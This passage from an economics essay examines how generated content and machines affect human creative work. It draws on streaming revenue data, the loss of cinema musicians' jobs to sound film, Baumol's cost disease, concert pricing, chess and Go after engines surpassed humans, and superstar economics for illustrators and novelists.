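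PMP Strategy drew its rates at which generated music would replace human work from interviews with about 50 people in the music and audiovisual industries and workshops with collecting societies, not from measured sales. CISAC has used the results to argue for regulation that would benefit many of the people consulted. Their expectations may have been right, but the forecast needs testing against independent data.

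Early data from Deezer goes against PMP Strategy's forecast. The firm expected generated music to earn about 5% of streaming revenue in 2025, but in November that year generated music made up only about 0.5% of Deezer's streams, and most of those were fraudulent and unpaid. Other services may have had a larger share because, unlike Deezer, they didn't exclude it from recommendations. Generated music would need at least 40 times its estimated share of genuine listening on Deezer to reach the forecast of 20% of streaming revenue by 2028.

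Revenue from recordings has kept growing. It rose 6.4% worldwide in 2025 to $31.7 billion, after growing 4.7% the year before, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global recorded music revenues hit $31.7B in 2025, up 6.4% YoY* (2026). US revenue rose 6.9% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, according to RIAA's *6.9% Growth Outpaces US Inflation as Streaming, Physical and Sync Revenues Rise* (2026). Vinyl and CDs brought in about 12% of US revenue but more than a third of the growth. Generated songs compete less directly with records that fans buy to own something by a favourite band.

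These totals show that generated music hasn't stopped people from paying for streaming, but not whether it has diluted musicians' income. Pro-rata payment can move money from human musicians to uploaders of generated tracks without changing the total. Even if generated tracks took a tenth of the royalties, growth in subscribers could keep the industry's revenue rising.

PMP Strategy also predicted that generated music would reduce songwriters' share of streaming revenue from 8.2% in 2023 to 7.5% in 2025 and 6.4% in 2028. Because this is a share, growth in subscriptions alone would not hide a loss. Changes in royalty rates could still affect it, so a fair test would compare songwriters' share with the rates that services had agreed to pay.

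## Live performance

Musicians who earn less from streaming because generated songs dilute the royalty pool can try to earn more from concerts. Software can make a recording for almost nothing, but people who buy a concert ticket usually expect to see somebody play. Machines have competed with live musicians for more than a century, and several past cases help show how far that expectation protects musicians.

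### What a ticket buys

A concert puts the audience in the same room as the performer and other people who like the music. It can't be repeated, and the number of seats is limited. An event can offer some of these attractions without the others. For example, a concert film in a packed cinema provides the company but not the performer.

Limited seats matter less than fans of the biggest acts might think. In *Rockonomics*, Connolly and Krueger (2005) analysed two decades of American box-office reports. Only a third of the tickets sold in 2003 were for sold-out concerts, and well-known acts filled just over 75% of their seats.

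A cheap recording can keep people away from a concert or attract them to it. Suppose 200 people in a town pay $10 each to hear a band, which brings in $2,000. If the band releases recordings and 80 of those people stay at home to listen, ticket sales fall to $1,200. But if 100 new people also discover the band through the recordings and buy tickets, sales rise to $2,200. Recordings are more likely to help an unknown band, because it has a small audience to lose and many potential listeners to gain.

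### Sousa's warning

In *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906), the American bandleader and composer John Philip Sousa argued that the phonograph and the self-playing piano would do harm. He predicted that children would stop practising once they could hear music at home without it, that families would stop buying cheap instruments, and that teachers would lose their pupils. It was "simply a question of time when the amateur disappears entirely", he wrote. He also expected country bands to vanish, and complained that machines, which needed no rest, did away with the breaks when dancers used to socialise.

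Amateurs still play in school bands, churches and bars, so Sousa's prediction was wrong as worded. A prediction that fewer families would make music at home would have been more reasonable, but harder to test. Sousa cited a British writer who had noticed such a decline and blamed it partly on young women's new love of sport. Sousa doubted that sport mattered much in America, but gave no figures.

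Sousa admitted that personal interest partly influenced him. American composers received nothing when companies sold their music on rolls or records, and *John Philip Sousa and ‘The Menace of Mechanical Music’* describes his article as part of a campaign to change copyright law. Congress gave composers a royalty on such copies in 1909. Sousa's own band also made many recordings, so in practice he hardly opposed the technology.

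His forecast was least accurate about who was in danger. He thought only machines and professional musicians would remain, but twenty years later machines put thousands of professionals out of work.

### The musicians who lost their jobs to sound film

The film industry had created many of these jobs itself. According to the American musicians' union journal, *International Musician* (1931), the first cinemas tried to do without music, but audiences missed the glamour of the theatre. Cinemas then hired musicians to accompany silent films. By 1926 about 22,000 musicians played in American cinemas, a fifth of the union's members, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010).

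Sound films came with their music already recorded. In August 1927 the United States had 140 sound projectors. By January 1931, 13,128 of its 21,993 cinemas had sound, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931). The Bureau counted working theatre musicians by the number who paid a union levy, which fell from 19,780 in 1928–29 to 9,795 two years later.

Owners had a strong financial reason to switch. Allegro puts the equipment at $9,000 to $15,000 and a 15-piece orchestra at close to $50,000 a year, so the equipment could pay for itself in less than four months. At the same pay per player, a cinema with three musicians would recover the cost in 11 to 18 months.

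The Depression began during the same period, so some of these musicians might have lost their jobs anyway. To separate its effects from those of sound film, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) studied Washington, D.C., which it believed the Depression had affected less than any other city of its size. All of Washington's cinemas had installed sound. In the segregated city, 108 musicians (60%) lost their jobs at cinemas for white audiences, and 21 (91%) lost theirs at Black cinemas. National attendance also points to technology as the main cause, since cinemas were dismissing musicians while weekly attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to Allegro.

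The cause of musicians' unemployment is harder to establish in Britain. When a member of parliament asked how many musicians were out of work because of sound film, the minister of labour replied that 4,478 musicians were wholly unemployed, but that nobody knew how many had lost their jobs for that reason (Hansard (1931)).

The American union tried to persuade audiences to demand live music. It paid for the campaign with a 2% levy on members' pay, and by the end of 1928 the fund held $1.5 million. TIME reported that the union's 1929 advertisement, which showed a robot plucking a harp beside a howling dog, ran in some 600 newspapers. The trade paper Exhibitors Herald World (1929) put the cost of the newspaper space at half a million dollars. The union set up a Music Defense League in 1930 to continue the campaign, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*.

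Strikes did little more than delay the loss of jobs. *Labor Troubles* describes how musicians in St. Louis received seven weeks' full pay without playing, and how some players kept their weekly wage for about ninety seconds of music per show. In 1936 the New York branch of the musicians' union began picketing cinemas and handed out 50,000 buttons, but it gave up in July 1937.

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) distinguishes labour that is only a means of making a product from labour that is the product. Buyers of an air conditioner don't care how many hours went into it, while concertgoers pay for the playing itself. Cinema musicians performed live, but they mattered little to the audience because most people had come for the film. The pattern of dismissals after sound film arrived supports this explanation. Grand theatres, which also put on concerts and variety acts, initially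 kept their orchestras of 50 to 75 players, while small cinemas that showed only films dismissed their one to seven musicians.

Even performers whom people came to see lost work to cinema. In 1917 touring theatre companies could play in 1,500 American buildings, but by 1927, before sound film spread, fewer than 500 remained. Nearly all of the more than 900 variety theatres that existed in 1919 became cinemas. On a national tour of 66 cities, the actress Ethel Barrymore found only 28 buildings that had been built for drama. Cinemas were comfortable and close to home, and offered three to five films for the price of one play. The producer David Belasco had written in 1919 that films did not threaten "real drama", a claim that held up better in New York than in the South, where live theatre had almost disappeared.

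The history of the theatre suggests that many people will accept a recorded performance when it is showing nearby and costs a third as much as a live one. A BBVA OpenMind article argues that no digital copy satisfies people's desire to hear music live or see a dancer perform, and this is certainly true of some people.

New jobs did appear. The heads of large cinema chains said that sound film had created more work for projectionists than it had destroyed for musicians, because union agreements required two licensed operators per machine instead of one operator and a boy. In Washington, however, the number of projectionists stayed about the same. Displaced musicians did not get the jobs that were added elsewhere. Only 500 or 600 musicians nationwide made a living from radio.

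The concert business that grew up later also employed different people. A violinist who was 40 in 1930, for example, was 75 when the Beatles played at Shea Stadium in 1965.

### Why a string quartet gets dearer

William Baumol and William Bowen explained in the 1960s why live performance tends to become expensive. In their example, quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, a 45-minute Schubert quartet takes four players a total of three hours of labour. Factories keep finding ways to make a car with less labour, but a quartet can't play the piece with two people or in half the time.

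Suppose everyone earns the same hourly wage, W, and wages grow at a rate r because factories become more productive. If musicians produce a units of performance per hour and factories start by producing b units of goods per hour, the costs per unit after t years are

performance: W·e^(rt) / a

factory goods: W·e^(rt) / (b·e^(rt)) = W / b

In a factory, rising productivity offsets the cost of rising wages. Musicians' productivity stays the same, so the cost of a performance rises as fast as wages do. If musicians' pay didn't keep up with wages elsewhere, fewer people would choose the job.

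For example, suppose four players earn $100 each for a concert in a hall with 100 seats, so the music costs $4 per seat. If wages grow by 2% a year, they double in 35 years and the music costs $8 per seat, while a factory product that cost $4 still costs $4. But the audience's pay has also doubled, so someone who earned $20 an hour now earns $40 and still works 12 minutes to pay for the music. The concert has become more expensive compared with goods, including recordings, but no less affordable.

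Whether people keep buying tickets depends on how they spend their extra income. Baumol thought some live arts would survive as luxuries, some would need donations or subsidies, and others would pass to amateurs, whom Sousa had expected to disappear. Arts organisations have since coped better than Baumol and Bowen feared, partly because demand grew and they found other income.

Amplification also lets musicians lower the cost per seat by playing to larger audiences. If the quartet played to 10,000 people instead of 100, the music would cost 4 cents per seat. Chamber music loses much of its appeal in an arena, but rock doesn't, which is one reason Baumol's argument applies better to a small club than to a stadium tour.

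### Free recordings and expensive concerts

American concert prices rose by 4.6% a year between 1981 and 1996, slightly faster than consumer prices at 3.7%. Baumol's explanation could account for that difference. Krueger (2005), in *The Economics of Real Superstars*, found that the average ticket price then rose by 82% between 1996 and 2003, while consumer prices rose by 17%. Baumol's explanation can't easily account for this faster rise, because musicians had not suddenly become less productive.

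Krueger tentatively blamed falling record sales, as people began to copy CDs and share music files. He called this the "Bowie theory" because the singer David Bowie had predicted that music would become "like running water or electricity" and had advised musicians to prepare for a lot of touring.

The theory depends on concerts helping to sell albums. Suppose a band can sell 5,000 tickets at $38 or 4,000 at $48.

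| | 5,000 tickets at $38 | 4,000 tickets at $48 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket revenue | $190,000 | $192,000 |
| Album income at $4 per concertgoer | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Total | $210,000 | $208,000 |

A band earns more from a lower ticket price as long as concertgoers also buy its albums, but once they can get the songs for free, it does better to raise the ticket price to $48 and play to fewer people. This fits the fall in ticket sales among well-known acts, from about 30 million a year in the 1990s to 22 million in 2003.

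Jazz is a rough comparison group because jazz fans downloaded less music relative to album sales. Jazz ticket prices rose by 20% between 1996 and 2003, while rock and pop prices rose by 99%. Jazz and rock also differ in many other ways, however, such as the cost of a stage show. Another possible cause was Clear Channel, which had bought up radio stations and concert promoters. But prices also rose sharply in Canada and Europe, and within the United States they did not rise faster where Clear Channel promoted more of the concerts. Connolly and Krueger still regarded the cause as an open question.

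Mortimer, Nosko and Sorensen (2012), in *Supply responses to digital distribution*, tested more directly whether free recordings advertise concerts. They compared album sales and concert revenue before and after the file-sharing service Napster arrived in 1999, for artists of differing popularity. File sharing reduced album sales but increased demand for concerts. Lesser-known artists benefited most, probably because more people discovered them, while the effect on big stars' concerts was negligible. Other changes around 1999, such as the spread of band websites, could also have helped small acts, so the study is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

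File sharing is too hopeful a precedent for generated songs, which are unlikely to help musicians in the same way. Someone who downloaded a song from Napster might buy a ticket to see the band that recorded it, but a wholly generated song has no band to see.

### Large tours and small venues

Most concert money goes to a few acts. Connolly and Krueger found that the top 1% of acts took 26% of American ticket revenue in 1982 and 56% in 2003, while the share of the bottom 95% fell from 38% to 16%. Part of the change may come from the data, because venues reported more of their concerts over time. If the additional reports came mainly from small acts, the top 1% would include more acts and take a larger share even if nothing else had changed. Econlife (2023) reports a 60% share for the top 1%, using figures to about 2017, so concentration seems to have risen only slightly after 2003.

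The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 why a few performers earn so much. When technology lets one comedian or singer reach a huge audience, people have little reason to settle for the second best. Recordings make a star famous everywhere, and amplification and video screens let the star play to a stadium. Ticket prices also roughly doubled after inflation between the early 1980s and 2013, rising by about 400% while prices in general rose by 150%, according to a summary of a talk by Krueger in Conversable Economist (2013).

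The largest concert companies are still growing. Live Nation, which promotes concerts and owns Ticketmaster, reported revenue of about $25 billion for 2025, up from about $23 billion the year before. The total includes ticketing fees and sponsorship, and much of it goes to artists and show costs, so it doesn't measure musicians' income.

Small venues are in a much weaker position. The Music Venue Trust, a charity that represents grassroots venues in Britain, reported that just over half of them made no profit in 2025. In 2024 the average profit margin of grassroots venues was about 0.5%. Britain's concert industry has introduced a voluntary £1 levy on arena and stadium tickets to help these venues.

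A full club can cover higher costs only by raising its prices, while an arena can also add expensive seats and sponsors. If a band of four plays to 200 people at $15 each, the tickets bring in $3,000. After $2,000 for the venue and promotion, each musician gets $250 before travel. If the venue and promotion cost 5% more and ticket prices stay the same, each musician gets $225, or 10% less.

Demand for live music can therefore grow while most musicians gain little from it. The damage may also take years to show, because today's arena acts generally learned to perform in smaller venues.

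### Concerts without the performer

ABBA Voyage, a concert by digital versions of ABBA, opened in London in 2022 and sells tickets to both Londoners and visitors. The group's four members, then in their seventies, spent five weeks performing in motion-capture suits. Visual-effects artists used the recordings to recreate them as they looked in the 1970s, on a huge screen in an arena for about 3,000 people. The show offers the company of an audience, a limited number of seats and a famous catalogue of songs, but ABBA's members are absent and their performance is fixed in advance.

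ABBA Voyage is good evidence that a concert does not need its stars present, but weaker evidence that it needs no people, because a live band of about ten musicians plays at every show. The production also cost about £140 million, so it was not cheap generated content, and audiences already loved ABBA's human-made songs. Since ABBA had not toured for four decades, the digital versions did not replace an ABBA tour, though they may have drawn customers away from other shows.

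Hatsune Miku never replaced a human singer. She is a cartoon character with a synthesised voice, which the Japanese company Crypton Future Media released as software in 2007. Fans write many of her songs, and thousands of people attend concerts where she appears as a projection, usually with human musicians. Her fans may value contact with each other and with the songwriters more than the presence of a singer.

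DJs are a much more common case. A DJ is present, chooses the music and responds to the crowd, but the sound comes mostly from recordings. Audiences that insist on a live performer may accept fewer performers than before. A couple who hire one DJ instead of a five-piece wedding band still have a live performer, but four fewer people have work. Sousa was closer to right about dance orchestras than about amateurs.

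### Who can live on concert income

Concerts were the main source of income for leading performers even before streaming. Among the 35 top-earning acts that toured in 2002, touring brought in 7.5 times as much as record sales, and only four earned more from recordings. The ratio is somewhat inflated because it leaves out artists who didn't tour that year. Consumers spent $11.8 billion on recordings in 2003 and only $2.1 billion on concert tickets, but record companies kept most of the recording money and charged the costs of making and promoting an album against the band's share.

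The band gets a larger share of the ticket money. In a typical contract described by Connolly and Krueger, the band receives the first $100,000 of ticket sales. The promoter takes the next $72,500 to cover expenses and a minimum profit, and the band gets 85% of anything above that. If tickets bring in $250,000, the band receives about $166,000, from which it pays for travel and its other costs. The band usually keeps the money from T-shirts as well.

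People who helped to make the recording have no automatic claim on this money.

| Worker | Usual income from a concert | Can it replace lost recording income? |
|---|---|---|
| Band with its own fans | A share of ticket sales, plus merchandise | Yes, if enough people come |
| Hired touring musician | A fee per show or per week | Only while an act needs them |
| Session player who doesn't tour | Nothing | No |
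| Songwriter who doesn't perform | A small licence fee when someone plays their songs | Rarely in full |
| Composer of background music | Usually nothing | No |

A studio violinist can try to join a touring orchestra, but most bands don't tour with an orchestra. Songwriters depend on others to perform their work and generally split the royalties with a publisher. Parents of small children, people with disabilities and musicians who live far from large cities may also be unable to tour, even if their recordings are popular.

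## Chess and the value of watching people compete

Concert audiences accept a lot of machinery as long as a person performs. Chess is a harder test of how much people value a human performer, because a spectator's phone can now find better moves than the players can. Phones do this with chess engines, programs that search possible sequences of moves and score the resulting positions.

### What commentators expected in 1997

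In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in New York. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, written after the second match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) admitted telling students after the first that machines would need many more years to challenge the best humans. Hartston (1997) came closer in *Go for its plug, Garry!*, giving Kasparov at most a couple of years at the top little more than a week before the champion lost.

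Much of the alarm was about machines in general. The Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997) warned that computers would grow beyond human control and understanding. Saletan's (1997) collection of press reactions included the argument that computers could take people's jobs without being as creative as people. The Economist's *Fool's mate* (1997) argued before the match that a Kasparov defeat would not matter, because chess was only a form of computation.

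Predictions that chess would die seem easier to find in later recollections than in articles from that month. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled "doomsday scenarios about people losing interest in chess". A chess teacher quoted by Chess Daily News in 2007 remembered players who had expected chess to die. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Taking on Deep Blue* (1997) pointed to the 4,000 children at a school championship in Tennessee and predicted that Deep Blue would never run short of opponents. Chabris, in *Brave New Chess World*, written just after the match, called chess more popular than ever.

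The fear also predated Deep Blue. In the late 1970s, Kenneth Rogoff, a grandmaster who became an economist, guessed that computers would put an end to chess. According to Kling in *Why humans can still play chess*, Rogoff gave this as one of his main reasons for retiring from competition.

Sponsors lost interest for a time. Rogoff recalled, in a passage quoted in Afflictor's *Many Feared That Players Would Become Obsolete If And When Computers Could*, that they balked at paying millions for a title match between humans when a computer seemed to be the real champion. But sponsors had another reason to hesitate between 1993 and 2006, when two rival organisations each had its own world champion.

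Computer chess lost sponsors too. IBM spent around $5 million on Deep Blue and the match, and marketing analysts valued the publicity at about $150 million, according to Saletan. Once IBM had that publicity, it shut the project down, and other computer chess projects lost their funding, according to Kasparov. Sponsors had paid to find out whether a machine could beat the champion, and Deep Blue had shown that it could.

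### How many people play and watch

Chess.com, the largest online chess platform, has 10 million daily active users, according to CVC, an investment firm that agreed in 2026 to invest in the company. People often judge the health of chess by the platform's number of accounts, which passed 250 million in early 2026, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026). That is 25 accounts for every daily active user. The account total overstates the number of active players because people who give up the game usually leave their accounts behind, and one person can open several.

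Daily figures understate the number of players, since someone who plays once a week is counted on only one day in seven. If everyone played that rarely, 10 million daily users would mean 70 million people. Use is still growing. The site averaged 9.7 million daily users in the first quarter of 2026, 17.7% more than a year earlier.

Game counts are less reliable over long periods. Chess.com's users played 2.6 billion games in that quarter, about 29 million a day. Sherwood News' *How the Chess.com empire makes more than $100M a year* reports 12.5 billion games for a full year, probably 2023, which is about 34 million a day. One total may include games that the other leaves out, such as those against the computer, so the difference is poor evidence of a decline.

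Tournament chess grew well before the recent boom. Quartz's *Why the chess community actually grew when computers learned to play* cites World Chess Federation figures showing that the number of active professional players nearly doubled between 2009 and 2014. "Professional" probably means anyone who played in officially rated events, many of whom pay to enter tournaments instead of earning a living from them.

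The 2021 world championship had a peak online audience of more than 613,000, and the 2023 match had 572,000, according to Statista's *Most popular live-streamed chess events worldwide as of April 2024* (2024). The peak fell by only about 7%, even though Magnus Carlsen, the best player in the world, had chosen not to defend his title in 2023.

Prize money has grown less. In 1997 IBM put up $1.1 million, with $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser (Hoekenga 2007, *Mind over Machine*). The 2023 title match offered $2.2 million, but American consumer prices had risen by about 90% in between, so the purse was worth hardly more than IBM's.

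Below the very top, prizes are small. At the 2022 Sinquefield Cup, one of the most prestigious tournaments, ten elite players competed for $350,000. The winner took $100,000, and the other nine averaged about $28,000. Players' total incomes are harder to track than prizes because their earnings from coaching, appearance fees and sponsorship are mostly private.

Some players now earn more from streaming their games and commentary online than from professional play, according to Prospect's *How content creation took over chess* (2024). Qiyu Zhou, a former world youth champion, gave up professional chess to stream. Streamers earn donations from viewers and sponsorship for being good company as well as for playing well, and Zhou told the magazine that losing now mattered less.

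### An uncertain result between people

Fans watch a title match to see who will win a contest between comparable people under shared rules. An engine can play better moves, but it can't provide that contest, so it isn't a substitute for these fans.

Chess ratings show how uncertain a result is. Under the Elo system, a player's expected score per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half, is

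1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Two grandmasters rated 2,800 can each expect half a point. Against an engine rated 3,600, either of them could expect about 0.01 points, or one draw in 50 games. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, passes on one expert's more generous estimate that a world champion might hope for one draw in ten. Engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines, so the formula is only a rough guide to games against people, but neither estimate leaves much suspense.

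In 1997 the score was level after five games, so the result was still in doubt. About 500 people watched on screens in an auditorium, most of them hoping Kasparov would win. A contest between a person and a machine can therefore draw a crowd, but only while the person has a chance of winning.

Engine championships show that an uncertain result may not be enough either. *Escaping checkmate* (Edmonds, 2018) reports that the engine Stockfish beat another engine, Houdini, by 10½–9½ in November 2017. Both played better than any human could. Yet human title matches hold the top two places in Statista's ranking, so any engine event it covers drew fewer than 572,000 viewers at its peak, which is only a loose upper limit on engine audiences.

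Edmonds thinks spectators want to watch humans because of their flaws, rivalries and changes of form. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it the way researchers have tested labels on art. Such a test would show viewers the same game and tell only half of them that engines played it.

### What engines gave the human game

Some people answered the pessimists by pointing out that running races survived the car. Kasparov called this a spurious analogy because cars don't help people run faster, while chess engines do affect how well people play.

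Engines help spectators too. A broadcast usually shows an evaluation bar beside the board, which fills with white or black according to the engine's evaluation of who is ahead. A score of +2 means White's advantage is worth roughly two pawns. A beginner who can't see why a move is bad can see the bar shift sharply, and may know about the mistake before the grandmaster who made it. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution (2023) that most viewers found little suspense in chess without such assessments.

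Training has also become much cheaper. By 2010 a $50 program for a home computer could beat most grandmasters, so a child no longer needed a professional trainer to practise against a strong opponent. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at 15 in 1958, a record that stood until 1991. Kasparov noted that it was then broken twenty times by 2010. IBM's *Deep Blue* links India's many chess stars mainly to computer training, though IBM has an interest in that explanation.

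However, chess engines cannot account for when online chess took off. *How AI Transformed Chess*, which compiles figures from other sources, gives the number of Chess.com accounts over time.

| Date | Accounts |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 10 million |
| 2017 | 20 million |
| June 2020 | 35 million |
| December 2022 | 100 million |
| February 2026 | 250 million |

People opened 65 million Chess.com accounts in the two and a half years after June 2020, nearly twice as many as in all the years before. Engines had already been stronger than the best human players for years. The pandemic had kept people at home since the spring, Netflix released its chess drama *The Queen's Gambit* in October 2020, and streamers were attracting large audiences. Chess.com attributes later growth partly to Gukesh Dommaraju of India, who became the youngest world champion in 2024. Engines may have added to the growth by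 helping newcomers follow broadcasts and check their own games, but account totals can't separate that effect from the others.

### Cheating, draws and cheaper expertise

A chess audience has to trust that the players are choosing their own moves. Rogoff (2011) reports in *Technology and Inequality* that the French federation had recently suspended three top players for conspiring to get computer help. In 2015 officials at a tournament in Dubai found a phone that the Georgian champion Gaioz Nigalidze had hidden in a toilet cubicle, and he received a three-year ban.

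One way to detect cheating is to check how often a player's moves match an engine's top-ranked moves. This works best against people who use an engine constantly. A grandmaster may need only one hint in a difficult position, which is too little to detect statistically. False accusations are also a problem on a large site. If a site tested 10 million honest players a day and the test wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would flag 100 honest players every day.

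Suspicion of cheating can do damage even without proof. In 2022 Carlsen lost to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup, withdrew the next day, and later accused Niemann of cheating more than he had admitted. Niemann had admitted cheating online at 12 and 16, but denied ever cheating in a tournament game. Chess.com concluded in a 72-page report that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, but found no concrete statistical evidence that he cheated against Carlsen. A judge dismissed Niemann's $100 million defamation lawsuit in 2023, and Chess.com let him back on the site.

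When the two met again in Paris in 2024, the organisers had reportedly hired a specialist in military operations and technology to prevent cheating. The full burden of such measures is hard to estimate because they require honest players' time and patience as well as security staff and software.

Engines have also made the start of many games less interesting, because players use them to work out opening moves at home and then memorise them. Erik Allebest, Chess.com's chief executive, said in Front Office Sports' *In Chess’ Fight For Attention, Its Most Important Event Is a Step* that one of the world's top ten had told him top players are barely playing before move 20. Allebest added that the player slows down on purpose to avoid looking reckless.

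Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, suggested in *How Computers Made Humans Better at Chess* (Morris, 2016) that good preparation may lead to more draws. The 2016 title match began with seven draws, and all 12 slow games in the 2018 match were drawn (Rogoff, 2018). But title matches had many draws before engines were strong, including 40 of the 48 games Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played in 1984–85. And in the 2023 match, five of the first eight games had a winner. Organisers can reduce draws by giving players less time. In blitz, where each player starts with as little as three minutes, surprise openings work better and mistakes are more common.

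Human analysis has lost more of its value than human competition has. When Fischer played Boris Spassky for the title in 1972, the players could stop after five hours and study the position overnight with their assistants. Organisers have since abandoned the practice, because anyone with an engine could find the best continuation at once. Amateurs now use their phones to mock grandmasters' mistakes. The commentator Danny King told Edmonds that young players neglect the classic games because they believe the machine can teach them everything.

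Anyone who just wants to know the best move can get it free from an engine, but people who want to see a contest still watch grandmasters. People also buy explanations from grandmasters, perhaps because an engine that finds a move doesn't explain it in words a learner can use. *State of Chess* reports that grandmasters still sell courses on Chessable, Chess.com's teaching platform.

### Teams of people and engines

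After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer during the game. He hoped that combining human strategy with machine calculation would produce better chess than either alone. In 1998 he tried it against Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Kasparov on the Human and the Machine* concludes that the computers cancelled out Kasparov's exceptional ability, though six games are a small sample.

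Teams of people and engines looked more promising in 2005, when two American amateurs using several engines won an online tournament that included grandmasters with their own engines. Their win suggested that skill at managing machines could matter more than skill at chess. In the 2018 Quartz article, Shopify founder Tobi Lütke still said that even the best engines would lose to a person working with a machine.

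That was probably out of date by then. Suppose a player disagrees with an engine ten times. If the player is right six times, overruling the engine helps. But if the player is right only once and can't tell which time, the team does better by accepting all the engine's moves, and the person adds nothing. In correspondence chess, where players may spend days consulting engines over a single move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Even a skilled player guiding an engine rarely beats an opponent who also has a good one.

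A HeraldNet newspaper column from about 2003 argued that the greatest chess players were keeping up with the machines. That was reasonable, since Kasparov drew matches against two commercial programs that year, but it was a mistake to expect the equality to last. People could make the same mistake about translation, where human checking is useful only while people can catch errors that the software can't.

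### Go and the players who left

Go is an ancient board game in which two players compete for territory on a board larger than a chessboard. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1. In the second game it made a move that commentators first took for a beginner's blunder and later regarded as brilliant.

Lee retired in 2019, at 36. He said that even if he became the best human player, there would still be an opponent nobody could defeat. He had also been in a long dispute with South Korea's professional Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason for leaving.

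Professional Go continued without Lee, much as chess had without Rogoff. A contest can keep its audience and still lose its meaning for someone who has spent a lifetime trying to play better than anyone or anything else. Players can also misjudge what will happen to their game. Rogoff left chess expecting computers to ruin it, but in 2023 he said that AI had so far made it more interesting (Marginal Revolution, *Ken Rogoff on chess and AI*, 2023).

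Go players also gained free programs stronger than any human within a few years of Lee's defeat, but Go seems to have had no worldwide boom like the one in chess after 2020. Strong engines evidently don't create a mass audience by themselves.

### Where a contest can protect human work

In 1997 Chabris thought that only politics, prejudice or IBM's reluctance could keep Deep Blue out of international competition. Kasparov wanted it to enter. Organisers instead kept the world title for people, and engines got their own championships. The separation works because chess fans who want a human champion have no reason to watch engines instead.

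A picture agency could ban generated images in the same way, but a customer who needs a photograph of an office meeting could get a generated one that works just as well from another supplier. Someone who needs a contract translated into Spanish wants the text and gains nothing from watching translators compete to produce it. In these markets, a ban would protect human work only if it covered every supplier.

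Sport and televised cooking contests are closer to chess. A frozen dinner doesn't compete with a cooking programme, because viewers don't eat the food they see. Literary prizes are a harder case, because readers may follow the competition but also buy the winning book to read, and judges can't check a novelist for machine help the way an arbiter can search a chess player for a hidden phone.

Chess also had few jobs to lose, since hardly anyone lived on prize money before Deep Blue. The game's survival therefore doesn't show that an occupation with tens of thousands of workers could survive the same change. Some people would watch an illustrator compete in a live drawing contest, but the company that used to hire her for its brochures would still need only a picture.

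## How many workers the remaining demand supports

Millions of people follow chess, but few players live on prize money. Illustration or songwriting could become similar if people keep paying for human work but most of the money goes to a few makers. Suppose buyers spend $10 million a year on human-made illustrations, and an illustrator needs $50,000 a year to make a living. If illustrators share the money equally, it supports 200 of them. If the ten most popular take 70%, the remaining $3 million supports at most 60 others. Buyers spend the same amount in both cases, but at least 130 fewer illustrators can live on it.

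### Why a few people can earn most of the money

Rosen's 1981 model of "superstars" helps explain why a few performers earn most of the money from concerts, and it also applies to novels. One novelist can supply everyone who wants a book at little extra cost, and reading two mediocre novels doesn't make up for missing a good one.

Buyers spend time on a work as well as money, which makes differences in quality matter more. In Rosen's model, the price a work can fetch is

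v·z − s

where z is its quality, s is the value of the time it takes, and v is what buyers pay for each unit of quality, counting both money and time. Suppose v is $1 and a novel takes time worth $20 to the reader. A novel of quality 30 sells for $10 and one of quality 33 for $13, so a book that is 10% better costs 30% more. It will probably sell more copies too. If it sells twice as many, its author earns 2.6 times as much.

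Now suppose that generated novels of quality 25 become free. Readers spend only their time on them, valued at $20, so each unit of quality costs $0.80 ($20 ÷ 25), and v falls to that amount.

| Quality of a human-made novel | Price before | Price after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $10 | $4 | −60% |
| 33 | $13 | $6.40 | −51% |
| 50 | $30 | $20 | −33% |

The price of a middling author's work falls by a larger percentage than the price of a star's, although both write as well as before. A preference for human authors would make both declines smaller.

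Rosen's model fits novels and recordings better than commissions. A designer who draws a logo for one bakery can't sell it to others, so even the best designer leaves work for other designers. The same is true of a painter who sells originals. Imas's experiments with art prints suggest that the human-made premium is strongest for unique objects. If so, each dollar of that premium may support more makers than a dollar spent on recordings.

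### What routine work pays for

Many creative workers live on routine commissions and do more ambitious work alongside them. Suppose an illustrator earns $30,000 a year from logos and brochures and $15,000 from children's books. If generated pictures replace two thirds of her routine work, her income falls from $45,000 to $25,000, even though publishers buy as many of her books as before. If she then takes an office job, the publishers lose an illustrator whose work they still want.

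Beginning illustrators, like new translators, need routine work for practice. A publisher is unlikely to trust a beginner with a whole picture book, but a bakery might pay a beginner $50 for a logo. Once the bakery can generate a logo, it has no reason to fund a beginner's training, because later clients would get most of the benefit. The resulting shortage of experienced illustrators might appear only ten years later.

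Freelancers are particularly vulnerable because they have no employer to train them. *Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz and Lopez, 2026) found that freelancers who used AI tools to teach themselves had no credible way to show clients what they had learned. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes a possible spiral in which falling demand pushes freelancers to rely on AI and give up deeper learning, which further reduces the value of their skills. Testing this would require following the same freelancers for years.

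*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Of these, 21 said they used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for freelancers, and 13 said both. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer and video editor, said that a logo used to take three to five days and AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most. If three days means 24 hours of work, clients would have to order 96 times as many logos to keep designers as busy as before. AI can still help the designers who get those orders.

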